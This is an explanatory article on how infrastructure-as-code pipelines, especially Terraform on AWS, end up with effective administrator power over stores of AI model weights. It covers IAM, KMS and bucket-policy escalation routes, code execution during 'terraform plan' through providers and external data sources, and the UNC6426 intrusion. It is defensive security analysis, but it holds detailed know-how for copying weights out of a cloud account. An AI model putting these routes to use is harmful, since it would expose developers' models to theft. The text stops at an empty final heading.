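# Infrastructure-as-code pipelines as administrators of AI model weight storage

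## Terraform, cloud permissions and where model weights are kept

Infrastructure as code means describing cloud resources, such as servers, networks and storage, in text files that a tool reads and uses to create them. HashiCorp's Terraform is probably the best known of these tools. AI developers that rent computing from AWS, Google or Microsoft have the same reasons as other customers to work this way. The files have a history, and nobody has to remember which settings they chose by hand. So the storage that holds a trained model, the key that encrypts it and the rules about who may open it often start as a few dozen lines of text, which an automated job turns into resources. The cloud permissions that job needs can come close to granting access to the model itself.

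### Model weights and where they sit

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights or more, which make up the model together with a fairly small amount of code describing the network's layout. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one disk. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume after a crash. Late checkpoints can be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

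Anyone who copies the weight files gets the trained model without paying for the chips and electricity used to train it. The thief can run the model on other hardware, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access, and can train it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The loss is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copied files the way it could change a stolen password. The research institute RAND has published a report on securing model weights.

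Files of this size are usually kept in object storage, a cloud service that holds files in named containers called buckets. On AWS that service is S3, and a separate service, the Key Management Service (KMS), holds encryption keys. The bucket and the key that encrypts its contents together make up the weight store. Google and Microsoft offer close equivalents.

### A new checkpoint bucket, from text file to cloud

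Suppose a training team needs a bucket for checkpoints from an upcoming run. An engineer makes a branch of the repository that holds the company's Terraform configuration and adds four blocks: the bucket, a KMS key and the policy that governs its use, a setting that makes this key the bucket's default for encryption, and a bucket policy that lets the training machines write files and the evaluation machines read them. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* describes the configuration as declarative, meaning that it specifies the end result and Terraform works out the steps. If the company has a module for this (a reusable package of configuration, often from a public registry), the engineer may need only one block that names the module and sets a few values.

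The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the shared one. The change is unreviewed until somebody with authority approves it. The engineer could run Terraform on a laptop, but teams tend to stop doing that as they grow, because every laptop would need its own copy of API keys and other sensitive inputs. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* describes the common move to a shared continuous integration service, which starts a job whenever code changes. The machine that executes the job is called the runner.

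The job first runs `terraform init`, which reads the configuration to find the backend, where the team keeps its state file. This file is Terraform's record of every resource it manages and of that resource's attributes. Init then downloads the source of any modules and installs the providers, the plug-ins through which Terraform communicates with outside services. The checkpoint change needs the AWS provider. Finally, init writes the chosen provider versions to a lock file, which HashiCorp's *terraform init command* tells teams to commit so that later runs pick the same versions.

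HashiCorp intends Terraform's init command to be the safe step. In 2023 it fixed a flaw that let a malicious configuration write arbitrary files during init. Its notice explained that init installs dependencies and gives users a chance to inspect them, whereas plan and apply treat the configuration as trusted and do not defend against hostile modules or providers. HashiCorp's own hosted service runs init and plan together, as do many home-made pipelines, so users often don't inspect the dependencies before plan runs.

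The pipeline then runs `terraform plan`, which starts the providers, queries the cloud for the current settings of the resources in the state file, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make the two match. For the checkpoint change, it lists four resources to add and none to change or destroy. The plan step makes none of these changes, but it does run programs on the runner with access to cloud credentials, and a malicious configuration can use this to execute its own code. The workflow in HashiCorp's *Automate Terraform with GitHub Actions* produces a plan for every commit to a pull request branch, so that code can run before anyone has read the change.

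A plan on a pull request is speculative, meaning nobody will ever apply it. Terraform refreshes its picture of the real resources to make the plan accurate but, as HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* notes, does not save the refreshed state. The reviewer reads the plan alongside the edited text to check whether it does what the change's author meant, and perhaps whether the timing is right, before approving the change.

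After the engineer merges the pull request, the pipeline plans again from the shared branch and saves the result to a file. This second plan can differ from the one the reviewer saw, because another pull request may have landed first or someone may have changed a resource by hand. HashiCorp therefore urges teams to review it too. The file needs protecting because, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it contains the full configuration and the input variables, with sensitive values in cleartext. It also contains a copy of the state, which may hold other secrets.

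`terraform apply` carries out the saved plan. It creates the key and the bucket, then the two settings that refer to them, and records all four in the state file. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation because, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing in the saved plan counts as approval. Human approval therefore has to come from a pipeline gate between the plan and apply jobs. If there is no gate, or if the `-auto-approve` option is on, a merge is applied to the cloud without a further approval step. HashiCorp recommends that option only for non-critical infrastructure, and a weight store is critical.

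If the plan and apply jobs run on different machines, the pipeline archives the whole working directory, including downloaded plug-ins, after the plan and unpacks it at the same path before the apply. The jobs may also use different credentials, such as read-only ones for the plan. Terraform cannot detect whether both sets of credentials give access to the same resources, so the team has to make sure both belong to the same cloud account.

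### Other tools of the same kind

CloudFormation is AWS's own service. The engineer submits a template, and AWS makes the changes and keeps the record of resources itself, so the customer has no state file to protect. With the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), engineers write a program in Python, TypeScript or another general-purpose language, and running it produces a CloudFormation template. Pulumi also uses general-purpose languages but has its own engine, with a preview, an update and a state record much like Terraform's. Even previewing a change in CDK or Pulumi involves running the author's program. OpenTofu, the most similar to Terraform, is an open-source fork that keeps Terraform's language and its init, plan and apply commands. Spacelift, a company that sells pipeline software, says OpenTofu was forked from Terraform version 1.5.6. HashiCorp had put newer versions under a more restrictive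 license.

Good figures on usage are scarce. Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, describe Terraform as the most widely adopted of these tools but don't give its share. Wei, Madhavji and Steinbacher (2025), in *Understanding Everything as Code*, found infrastructure as code in 91 of the 128 papers and articles they selected on managing systems through code. That count measures what people write about and only loosely reflects what they run.

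### Roles and the credentials a job receives

Each request from the AWS provider carries credentials, which AWS uses to decide what the sender may do. A pipeline's credentials come from its deployment role. *IAM roles*, a guide to AWS's access-management service (IAM), defines a role as an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent access key. Trusted users and services can assume the role and receive temporary credentials. Its permissions are set by policies, which are documents that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. For example, a policy might allow a role to create only buckets whose names begin with "checkpoints".

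Older pipelines often kept a permanent access key in the settings of the continuous integration service, and anyone who stole it could use it until someone noticed. GitHub, whose Actions service runs many of these pipelines, supports OpenID Connect, which removes the need for a stored key. A cloud administrator first sets up a trust relationship that lets certain workflows request credentials for a certain role. Each time a job runs, GitHub generates an identity token with claims about the workflow, such as its repository and branch. The job presents this token to the cloud provider, which checks it against the trust relationship and returns an access token that GitHub describes as "only valid for a single job".

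If that trust relationship accepts any job from the repository, the job that plans an unreviewed change can get the same role as the job that applies an approved one.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leaked secret, but they do much less about a hostile program inside the job, which can use them until they expire. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, the temporary credentials of an AWS virtual machine are available to every application running on it. The same is true of a runner unless someone has isolated its steps. Expiry also doesn't undo changes already made, so if a job rewrites a bucket policy, the new policy stays in force.

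### Managing a bucket and reading its contents

Cloud companies distinguish between managing a resource and using it. In Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, for example, a customer creates a storage account through the control plane and reads and writes its data through the data plane. A control-plane permission lets its holder create, configure or share a resource, and a data-plane permission lets its holder read or write what is inside. The checkpoint bucket needs both kinds, at different times and for different roles. The S3 rows below follow AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*.

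| Action | Permissions on AWS | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Create the bucket | `s3:CreateBucket` | control-plane |
| Make the new key its default | `s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration` | control-plane |
| Set the bucket policy | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | control-plane |
| Look at the bucket policy during a plan | `s3:GetBucketPolicy` | control-plane |
| Upload a checkpoint in parts | `s3:PutObject`, `kms:GenerateDataKey`, `kms:Decrypt` | data-plane |
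| Download a checkpoint | `s3:GetObject`, `kms:Decrypt` | data-plane |

The permission names are easy to confuse. `s3:GetBucketPolicy` returns a few lines of settings and `s3:GetObject` returns the weights, so a policy author who allows `s3:Get*` to save typing allows both. Checkpoints are large enough that software uploads them in parts, and a multipart upload under a KMS key also requires the decrypt permission. A training role that can only write checkpoints therefore already has one of the two permissions it needs to read them.

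The cloud company also built gaps into the boundary between the planes. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the Owner and Contributor roles allow someone to manage a storage account but give no direct right to the data in it. Holders of either role can still obtain the account's storage keys, and Microsoft acknowledges that various client tools accept those keys for access to the data.

### Two permissions for one encrypted file

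To download a checkpoint, a role needs `s3:GetObject` for the file and `kms:Decrypt` for the KMS key, and the download fails if either is missing. Both are needed because S3 encrypts each file with a data key and stores beside the file a copy of that data key, which KMS has encrypted under the KMS key. According to AWS, S3 sends this copy to KMS during a download, KMS decrypts it, and S3 uses the result to decrypt the file, so the person downloading never handles a key.

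This holds for a customer managed key, which the account creates and controls, but not for S3's default encryption. Since January 2023, S3 has automatically encrypted every new file with keys it manages itself, and `s3:GetObject` is enough to read those files. If the engineer had left out the third block, the files in the checkpoint bucket would still be encrypted, and an auditor could truthfully record them as encrypted, but that one permission would be enough to read them.

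Policies in several places can grant or refuse permission to read the object and permission to use the key. A role's own policy or the bucket policy can allow `s3:GetObject`. The bucket policy cannot grant KMS permissions, so editing it alone will not let a role use a customer managed key. Those permissions come from the key policy, the role's policy or a grant, which is a separate way to delegate access in KMS. Every KMS key has exactly one key policy, and AWS states that nobody, including the account's root user and the key's creator, can use a key unless they are explicitly allowed to and not denied.

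The default key policy relaxes this requirement considerably. It contains a statement that, according to AWS, lets the account delegate every KMS action through ordinary IAM policies. Anyone who can edit role policies in the account can then grant `kms:Decrypt`. Without the statement, a role policy that allows the action has no effect, although one that denies it still works. For a role in another AWS account, its own policy, the bucket policy and the key policy must all allow access.

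S3 can also refuse a request because of policies outside the role, the bucket and the key. The causes AWS lists for denied S3 requests include network endpoint policies, permissions boundaries (which cap what a role can do) and service control policies, which an organization sets above its accounts and no role in an ordinary member account can override. A deny in any of these takes precedence over an allow elsewhere.

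In the checkpoint example, the evaluation role ends up with both permissions needed to read the weights, `s3:GetObject` and `kms:Decrypt`. The training role has `kms:Decrypt` and permission to write. If its author was careful, the deployment role has neither `s3:GetObject` nor `kms:Decrypt`, so a list of who can read the weights would leave it out. But the deployment role applies the bucket policy and the key policy in the engineer's pull request.

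## Why the deployment role ends up with administrator power

The deployment role in the checkpoint example starts without permission to read weight files, but it could grant itself that permission in one apply. This can happen even if the engineer who wrote its permissions made no mistake, because the permissions needed to create the weight store also let the role control who can read the files in it.

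### What the checkpoint change requires

AWS publishes the permission required for each S3 operation, and KMS has its own set of permissions. The table lists the permissions the deployment role needs to create and maintain the checkpoint bucket. It includes a public access block, which stops policies from making a bucket public, because ready-made bucket modules often add one.

| Permission | Why the pipeline needs it | What else it allows |
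|---|---|---|
| `s3:CreateBucket` | Create the bucket | Nothing that affects existing data |
| `s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration` | Make the new KMS key the default | Return the bucket to S3's own keys |
| `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | Admit the training and evaluation roles | Admit any other role, including one in another account |
| `s3:DeleteBucketPolicy` | Clear the policy when the team retires the bucket | Remove deny rules that the policy contains |
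| `s3:PutBucketPublicAccessBlock` | Set the public access block | Remove the block |
| `kms:CreateKey` | Create the key with its first policy | Nothing that affects existing keys |
| `kms:PutKeyPolicy` | Change the key's policy later | Let any role decrypt |

Every permission in the table except the two that create resources can change who reads the data. The encryption setting is the least obvious of these. A role that can set a bucket's default encryption can also reset it. Files already in the bucket would stay encrypted under the customer managed key, but `s3:GetObject` alone would then be enough to read new checkpoints that rely on the default. Training software can avoid this by naming the KMS key in every upload.

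An IAM policy can limit `s3:PutBucketPolicy` to buckets with certain names. But no IAM condition can check the text of the new bucket policy, so IAM cannot allow the engineer's version and block one that adds another reader.

### Editing a policy amounts to reading the data

In general, anyone who can edit a bucket's policy, its key's policy or the roles in its account can give themselves read access to its contents. The deployment role can do this for the checkpoint bucket with two edits, adding itself to the bucket policy as a reader and to the key policy as a role that may decrypt. It can then download checkpoints as the evaluation machines do.

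AWS accepts this argument about its own tools. The CDK needs a few roles in an account before it can deploy there, and AWS supplies a template that creates them. Version 7 of the template removed the deployment role's direct access to buckets in the account, but AWS notes in the version history that the role "is effectively an administrator" and could make a bucket readable through CloudFormation anyway. The role could therefore still reach the same files after the change.

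Most exceptions to this rule involve the encryption key. A pipeline with no rights over the customer managed key, directly or through IAM roles, cannot decrypt the weights even if it grants itself access to the bucket. On AWS, managing the bucket and the key with different pipelines therefore protects the weights, provided that nobody resets the bucket's default encryption.

A stricter key policy also limits what someone who controls the account's roles can do. If the team leaves out the default statement that lets IAM policies grant access to the key, an administrator can't gain the ability to decrypt just by creating a powerful new role. But the key policy still has to name the evaluation role, which is managed in IAM. An administrator who can change who may assume that role can assume it themselves and decrypt.

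The role that sets a key's policy normally remains able to rewrite it. AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* explains that, by default, a new key policy must allow the caller to change the policy again, so a pipeline cannot create a key and then remove its own control of the policy. If a CloudFormation user tries to create a key with a policy that breaks this rule, creation fails with a message that the policy will not allow future updates, as AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve the error I receive when I use AWS* describes. Control of the policy matters because key administrators, who have no direct right to decrypt, can give themselves and others further permissions by changing the policy and creating grants, as AWS's *Default key policy* warns.

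The caller can switch the check off, but AWS has it for a good reason. If the only user named in a key policy is later deleted, the key becomes unmanageable and the owner has to ask AWS Support for help. When the key protects months of training, a team may reasonably worry more about being locked out than about the power its pipeline holds.

Organization-level denies and permissions boundaries can also defeat the rule.

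Someone who can edit the access policy but not read the weights must change the policy before copying them, and that change leaves a record. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records policy changes by default but records individual S3 downloads only if the customer turns that on. A defender who is watching may therefore have a better chance of noticing the new policy than the copying.

### Other rights that become access to data

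Policy edits are the plainest route. An assessor who searches only for `s3:PutBucketPolicy` and `kms:PutKeyPolicy` will miss several others.

A KMS grant doesn't change the key policy, so a reviewer who reads only the policy will not see the grant. Some organizations also write policies that let any role use a key that carries a certain tag, so anyone who can edit the key's tags can change who can decrypt.

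S3 replication copies new files to another bucket, which may belong to a different account. A single permission, `s3:PutReplicationConfiguration`, is enough to create or replace the replication configuration. S3 does the copying under a role that needs access to the source files and, if they are encrypted, to the key. A pipeline that can create roles can create this one too. Once replication to another account is configured, S3 copies each new checkpoint there automatically.

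S3 buckets can also be shared through access control lists, which are older and less visible than bucket policies and attach permissions to buckets and single files. New buckets have these lists disabled. Anyone with permission to change a bucket's ownership setting can enable them again, because removing that setting returns the bucket to a mode in which the lists work and whoever uploads a file owns it.

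The right to create roles is the broadest on the list. AWS explains in a post for CDK users that a developer who is allowed to create roles can create one with more permissions than their own. The right to pass an existing role to a service has a similar effect. Someone who is allowed to start a CloudFormation deployment and pass it a powerful role can use that role's permissions without holding them.

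Tools that look for privilege escalation routes don't find all of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* presents a catalogue of 65 such routes on AWS, and every open-source tool it evaluated missed the same 27 (42%). One less documented route is a small variation on the CloudFormation route, using the feature that deploys a template to many accounts at once. A clean scan of a deployment role is therefore weak evidence that the role cannot reach the weights.

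Several teams often deploy into one account, where their pipelines can affect each other's storage. AWS warns that a CloudFormation deployment can replace the policy on a resource in a different stack (a group of resources deployed together). A pipeline for an internal website could therefore rewrite the policy on the checkpoint bucket if its role has permission to change bucket policies and isn't limited to the website's own resources.

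### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's nearest equivalent to a policy edit is the `setIamPolicy` permission, which has separate versions for whole projects and for single resources such as buckets. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) advises defenders to watch for a pipeline's account using the project-level version to give an unknown identity the owner role. It also advises against letting a deployment account create roles or other service accounts (identities for programs).

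The same report suggests that the pipeline's own identity should have few rights and borrow those of a separate account with the minimal roles for deployment. One of its examples of a minimal role is `roles/storage.objectAdmin`, which gives control over the objects in a bucket, including permission to read them. That may suit a pipeline that publishes a website, but on a weight store it would let the pipeline read the weights without changing any access policy.

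On Azure, a pipeline with the Contributor role can also read the weights without editing a policy, because it can obtain the storage account's keys. A team can turn off access by key, but Contributor can turn it back on because it can change the storage account's settings. The Owner role can do all this and can also assign data-reading roles to itself or others.

### The CDK's default role

A Terraform team has to write or choose its deployment role's permissions, but the CDK provides them by default. Its preparation step, bootstrapping, creates five roles. One starts deployments, two upload files and container images, and one looks up information. CloudFormation uses the fifth, the execution role, to make the changes. AWS states that by default this role has the AdministratorAccess policy and no permissions boundary.

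Any identity in the account can start a deployment if its own policy lets it assume the deployment role. A customer can replace AdministratorAccess with narrower policies during bootstrapping. When a customer trusts another account to deploy, the tool requires them to specify the policies explicitly, but AWS's example specifies AdministratorAccess. AWS says that bootstrapping one account twice for two teams provides no isolation unless someone scopes the execution role very precisely.

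AWS defends the default by calling it "difficult and complex" to list every permission that CDK users need, and says that a detailed list may not fit within the maximum length of an IAM policy. The permissions a deployment needs depend on the services involved, the current state of the stack and whether something fails halfway. Undoing a failed change takes delete rights as well as create rights, and without delete rights the stack can need a lot of manual work to repair. AWS recommends broad permissions with guardrails that developers cannot remove.

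In a GitHub discussion titled *(bootstrap): Least privilege deployments with CDK V2*, a user with a locked-down AWS environment reported that they couldn't get the new default arrangement to work there. They could finish moving from version 1 only by using an older mode, which deploys with the permissions of the person running it.

AWS's productivity argument is probably right for most accounts. It is much weaker for an account that holds a frontier model, where the guardrails have to provide all the protection and a stalled deployment is a minor problem. AWS advises against using the CDK where untrusted identities might perform CloudFormation deployments.

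An automated audit may also flag the wrong permission. AWS's Security Hub flags the CDK's deployment role because one of its policy statements allows decryption with any key. AWS reasonably replies that the statement works only through S3 and only where the key's own policy allows it. Neither the finding nor the reply covers the role's access through CloudFormation, which is what makes it an administrator.

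### UNC6426, from a stolen token to administrator

In 2025 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an intrusion that used a role of this kind. Google Cloud tracks the intruder as UNC6426 and gives the timeline in relative days to protect the victim's identity.

The attack began on August 24, 2025, when an unknown group inserted credential-stealing code into the package for Nx, a popular set of programming tools. An employee of the victim later opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, the plug-in updated itself, and the malicious code ran. It tried to use an AI tool on the employee's machine to find files likely to contain credentials. It also took the employee's GitHub access token and posted it to a public repository. The group used the token to enter the victim's GitHub the same day.

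Two days after the first infection, UNC6426 explored the victim's GitHub with Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets from build systems by running malicious pipelines in them, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account. On the third day, it used that account to exploit the OpenID Connect trust between GitHub and AWS and got temporary credentials for the Github-Actions-CloudFormation role in the production environment.

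The role could deploy CloudFormation stacks, and its permissions were broad enough for a stack to create IAM roles. UNC6426 deployed a stack solely to create a new role and attach AdministratorAccess to it. CloudFormation requires callers to acknowledge that a template creates roles, but this guards against accidents, and the intruder included the acknowledgement in the request. UNC6426 went from the stolen token to full administrator access in less than 72 hours.

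UNC6426 used the new role to copy files from the victim's S3 buckets, decrypt application keys, and shut down production servers and databases. It also renamed the victim's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The victim noticed three days after the first infection and quickly removed the intruder's access. Google does not say how many files UNC6426 copied.

None of the AWS steps required a software flaw in AWS. The trust relationship allowed the job to assume the role, and the role had the rights somebody had given it. If the account had held the checkpoint bucket and the key had used the default policy, the new administrator role would have had both permissions needed to download the weights.

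After the intrusion, Google recommended that roles like this one should not have permanent permission to create roles or attach policies to them, and should get it only for a limited time after a second approval. That would have delayed or stopped this intruder. Google also recommended letting a pipeline update existing stacks but not create new ones. This does little on its own, because an update can also add an administrator role.

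Google does not say that the stolen files included model weights, so the case is evidence that attackers can use this route, but not that they have used it to steal weights. Whether anyone has done so is hard to establish from public reports. Google did not identify the victim or say what the files contained, and a report of the same intrusion at an AI developer could look much the same.

### How the role grows

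Google calls the role in that case "overly permissive", but few people set out to write such a role. In *Minimally Privileged Terraform* (2021), Mike Knepper, a developer at the consultancy 8th Light, describes how the permissions accumulate. A team applies part of a module, runs into a missing permission, adds it and tries again, many times over. Only missing permissions stop the work, so each of these errors leads the team to add permissions, never to remove them.

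AWS consultants Morris, Fotouhi and colleagues write in *Provision least-privilege IAM roles by deploying a role vending machine solution* that developers sometimes grant broad permissions during development and neglect to reduce them once the code works. This leaves a powerful role that a security engineer may never have reviewed. If several teams share the role, it also has every permission that any of them has ever needed, and nobody can safely remove one without asking all the teams.

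Some roles gain permissions without anyone editing them. A policy that allows every KMS action beginning with "Put" will cover any such action AWS adds later. AWS can also change the policies it maintains for customers. In December 2021, it mistakenly added `s3:GetObject` to one that was meant to give access only to metadata.

That last example comes from *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), which measures surplus permissions in serverless applications, small programs that a cloud company runs on demand, in this case on AWS Lambda. The study covers the roles these programs use while running, not the roles that deploy them. Its tool, PrivLess, reads an application's source code, works out which permissions its calls to AWS need, and compares them with the permissions its developers granted.

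Across 789 applications from public GitHub repositories, developers had granted 538,390 permissions, counting each one that a wildcard covers, but the code needed only 1,896. That is an average of about 680 granted and 2.4 needed per application. (The paper's introduction gives lower averages, which do not fit these totals.) The medians were 9 granted and 1 needed, and 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. The average is so high because of the 184 applications that used wildcards, which account for about 98% of all permissions granted. The other 605 had about 15 each.

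The study also found 93 applications with permissions that could let an intruder gain further privileges, but only 19 of those applications needed them. In one application, a single wildcard for a deployment service granted 517 of the 570 permissions, and the running program did not need that service.

These ratios don't carry over to deployment roles. A role that builds infrastructure legitimately needs far more permissions than a program that reads one table, so its surplus would look smaller. PrivLess also misses some calls, such as those made through third-party libraries, and in tests on five applications its reduced permissions broke one working function. The habit of granting access to a whole service to get past an error message probably does carry over. In a deployment role, full access to S3 includes permission to rewrite bucket policies.

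### Narrowing the role, and what it costs

Knepper's team narrowed Terraform's access in stages. It began with a user that had administrator rights and permanent keys, then moved those rights to a role whose credentials expire after an hour by default. Next, it separated the role that reads and writes the state file from the role that creates resources. It also split the resource-creating role by service, so the public API and the data-processing system each had their own.

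The separation between roles is weaker if one user can still assume all of them. Knepper says this user must know each role's identifier and the external ID, which works as a sort of password. In the example, both appear in the Terraform configuration, where anyone who can read the repository can find them.

The team was also considering a provisioning role that would ship inside each shared module, with exactly the permissions that the module needs. This would spare the module's users the trial and error and make the permissions even narrower, but it would mean managing many more provider configurations. Another idea was to leave out delete rights and add them briefly when required, which Knepper expected to be a nuisance in development accounts. Leaving them out would protect checkpoints from destruction but not from copying.

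Morris and colleagues describe a more centralized arrangement, which they call a role vending machine. A developer who needs a pipeline role submits a request as Terraform code to one shared repository, giving the AWS account, the GitHub repository and the permissions wanted. The security team can review the request there and reject it if the permissions are too broad. The resulting role works only for the named repository and usually only for its main branch, so a pull request from another branch cannot use it. Morris and colleagues also suggest limiting each role to resources whose names start with an agreed prefix.

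Setup requires preparing one account to run the machine and installing two roles in every account it serves. The code works only with GitHub Actions and Terraform. Developers who find the process slow may create roles some other way, so the organization has to block that too. By default, every role the machine issues also gets AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy, which avoids repeated rounds of fixing missing permissions but grants access well beyond the repository's own resources. The machine can also create pipeline roles in every account it serves, so an attacker who got a bad change through its review would not need to compromise any other pipeline.

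*How to secure CI/CD pipelines without burning developer productivity to the ground* (2024) argues that much of this effort is wasted because, beyond a certain point, a team works harder and harder to prevent things that are unlikely to happen. It favors a permissive role that is hard to abuse, and a separate AWS account for each environment and, in large organizations, for each team. A compromised pipeline then reaches only one account.

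For model weights, the post is right about separate accounts but less convincing about permissive roles. Moving the checkpoint bucket and its key to their own account stops unrelated pipelines, such as the website's, from reaching the weights more reliably than trimming permissions in a shared account. But the new account still needs a pipeline, and if that pipeline writes the bucket and key policies, it can read the weights.

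The remaining option is to take control of the policies away from the deployment role. The training team's pipeline could create buckets and adjust settings such as retention periods, while a second pipeline, owned by the security team, would set the access policies, the encryption default and the roles. The second pipeline would still effectively be an administrator, but it would run rarely and from a small repository. Whenever a new evaluation machine needed to read a checkpoint, perhaps in the middle of a run, the training team would have to send the security team a request and wait.

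## How code runs during a plan

The job that prepares a plan often holds the deployment role's credentials, and Terraform starts several programs during that job. An attacker who controls one of those programs can use the role to reach the checkpoint bucket before a reviewer opens the pull request.

### What init and plan execute

During a plan, Terraform starts providers, which are ordinary programs with the same rights on the runner as Terraform. They can read files, open network connections and start other programs, even if the plan ends with nothing to change. People usually call a plan read-only, which correctly describes Terraform's own behavior but doesn't limit what providers can do.

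Init downloads providers to the runner, and plan runs them. In *Terraform CI code execution restrictions*, which describes how Mercari protects its pipelines, Frank notes that anyone can publish a provider in the public Terraform Registry. By default, init downloads every provider the configuration mentions, using the latest version unless someone has specified another. A pull request can therefore add a new program to the runner with a few lines of text.

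Ward (2024), in *GitFlops*, tested this for the security company Snyk by writing a provider for a cloud service that doesn't exist. The provider's only real function was to open a connection back to Ward's machine, which it did as soon as Terraform loaded it during a plan.

An attacker can also use data sources instead of a custom provider. These are configuration blocks that look something up, such as the current cloud region. Terraform reads most of them during the plan because it needs the results to work out the changes. It postpones a read until the apply only if the lookup depends on something that doesn't exist yet.

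HashiCorp's official `external` provider has a data source that starts a program on the runner and reads the program's output. This is useful when teams need information from a service that has no provider. But the program can be a script that arrived in the same pull request, and in Ward's test a plan ran such a script.

Another official provider, `http`, has a data source that sends a web request and returns the reply. It starts no local program, but the configuration's author chooses the address and can include values that Terraform has read elsewhere, such as the text of a file on the runner. This would be impractical for moving terabytes of weights, but it could send out a set of credentials, which is only a few hundred characters long.

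Modules contain configuration and perhaps some scripts, but no compiled program. They can include either of these data sources and can require providers not named in the main configuration. Adding one line that names a module may therefore bring in scripts, data sources and providers.

Init is only slightly safer than plan. When HashiCorp fixed its 2023 flaw in init, it explained that the flaw gave an attacker extra privileges only where a team checked its dependencies between init and plan. Otherwise, the attacker could wait for the plan to run. Terraform also downloads modules with a library called go-getter, and HashiCorp listed two new security flaws in that library in September and October 2026. One was in how it unpacks archives, and the other was in how it downloads directories from cloud storage.

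### Which credentials the code can reach

Ward connected a test repository to Terraform Cloud, HashiCorp's hosted service (now HCP Terraform), gave it credentials for an AWS account, and left all other settings at their defaults. Ward then opened a pull request, the service planned it automatically, and Ward got a command line on the temporary container running Terraform. The container's environment variables included the same AWS credentials that an apply would have used.

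Short-lived credentials don't prevent this. *Terraform Cloud token abuse turns speculative plan into remote code execution* (McBride, 2025) describes a test attack by the security firm Pen Test Partners on a company that used federated login for its pipelines. The runner held files with temporary tokens for AWS and Google Cloud. The testers copied the tokens to their own machine and used them there. The Google token lasted about an hour, which is long enough to change a bucket policy.

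Code that runs during a plan may also be able to use other credentials on the runner. Terraform needs access to the state file, and the job may hold a token for downloading private modules. If the runner is a cloud virtual machine, it may have its own role. In GitHub Actions, when a job has permission to request an identity token, any program in that job can request one and use it to assume any role that the cloud's trust relationships allow, which may include roles not named in the workflow.

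In the checkpoint example, hostile code in the plan job could make the two policy edits that open the weight store, this time to an outside AWS account. An attacker could then copy the weights from that account after the job had ended, without passing them through the runner. A plan role without write permissions would block those edits, although read access alone still exposes a lot.

### HashiCorp's trust model

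HashiCorp wrote in its notice on the init flaw that Terraform "does not attempt to defend against malicious modules and providers" during plan and apply. That is reasonable on an engineer's laptop, because the engineer wrote or chose the configuration and running it is much like running any other program.

Running code during a plan is a poor fit for a pull-request pipeline. The plan is there to help a reviewer decide whether to trust a change, but the pipeline has to run the change's code to produce it.

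Ward tested five products that automate Terraform in this way: Terraform Cloud, Atlantis, Digger, Env0 and Terrateam. The attack worked on all five in their default configuration. HashiCorp and the developers of Atlantis already warned about it in their documentation. The developers of the other three had not known about it, agreed that it was serious and added warnings. Digger's developers were also considering further measures.

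Ward argues that the products should restrict providers and data sources by default because warnings are not enough. That seems right, since a customer who follows the ordinary setup guide ends up giving cloud credentials to everyone who can open a pull request, and few customers would choose that if asked.

### Pull requests, forks and comments

For a private repository, the likely attacker is someone who has write access or has taken over the account of someone who does. At Mercari, many teams keep their infrastructure in one large repository, so the accounts that could start a plan far outnumber the people who approve changes. According to eSecurity Planet's *North Korean Hackers Hide Mac Backdoors in Fake Terraform Job Tests* (2026), hackers used fake job tests to plant backdoors on developers' Macs and get at their access to cloud and source-code systems.

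Someone with write access to the repository may be able to run code during a plan without using Terraform's features. When a pull request comes from a branch of the same repository, GitHub by default runs the branch's version of the workflow file, so the author can add a step to the job that plans the change. Frank uses the term direct poisoned pipeline execution for attacks that alter the pipeline's own definition, and indirect for those that alter a file the pipeline reads, such as a Terraform configuration. Blocking only the indirect kind adds little protection. Mercari moved its pipeline definition to a separate repository with stricter access.

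Forks are a concern mainly for public repositories, where a stranger can copy the repository and propose a change from the copy. By default, GitHub withholds secrets and identity tokens from jobs triggered by these proposals, so a plan that needs cloud access fails. To avoid this, teams sometimes switch to a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs with the privileges of the target repository. This is safe for a job that only labels the pull request, but unsafe for one that downloads and runs the proposed code, and planning a Terraform configuration amounts to running it.

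Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes a bot that looked for this mistake. It opened pull requests that looked harmless but hid commands in places such as a script, a branch name or a file name. Vulnerable workflows ran the commands and leaked access tokens.

Many pipelines also start a plan when someone writes a particular comment on a pull request. If the workflow doesn't check who wrote the comment, anyone able to comment can start the job. A mailing list post archived by Openwall (2026) advises maintainers to check the commenter's relationship to the project. The comment's text can also be dangerous if the workflow doesn't sanitize it. Trend Micro reports that an attacker used an unsanitized pull request comment to publish releases through the build system of elementary-data, an open-source project.

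A trusted engineer may read a change and comment to start the plan, but the author may push a new commit before the job fetches the code. The approval should therefore apply only to the commit the engineer read.

### Plans that need no pull request

In the Pen Test Partners exercise, the testers took over a desktop support administrator's account and found credentials for Terraform Cloud, without ever having access to the repository. Terraform's command-line program stores the Terraform Cloud token unencrypted in the user's home directory after login.

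The workspaces the testers wanted to reach took their changes from GitHub, so Terraform Cloud refused any apply started from the command line, but it accepted speculative plans. The testers' token had the "plan" permission, which HashiCorp intends for people who may propose changes but need approval to make them. The testers wrote a configuration with an external data source, named the target workspace in it and ran a plan. Their code then ran on the hosted runner with that workspace's cloud credentials.

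The testers opened no pull request and added no commit, so a company that relies on review in GitHub would have seen nothing there. An assessor should therefore list everyone whose token can start a plan, as well as everyone who can write to the repository. The first list may be longer, because permission to start a plan sounds harmless.

### The November 2026 campaign

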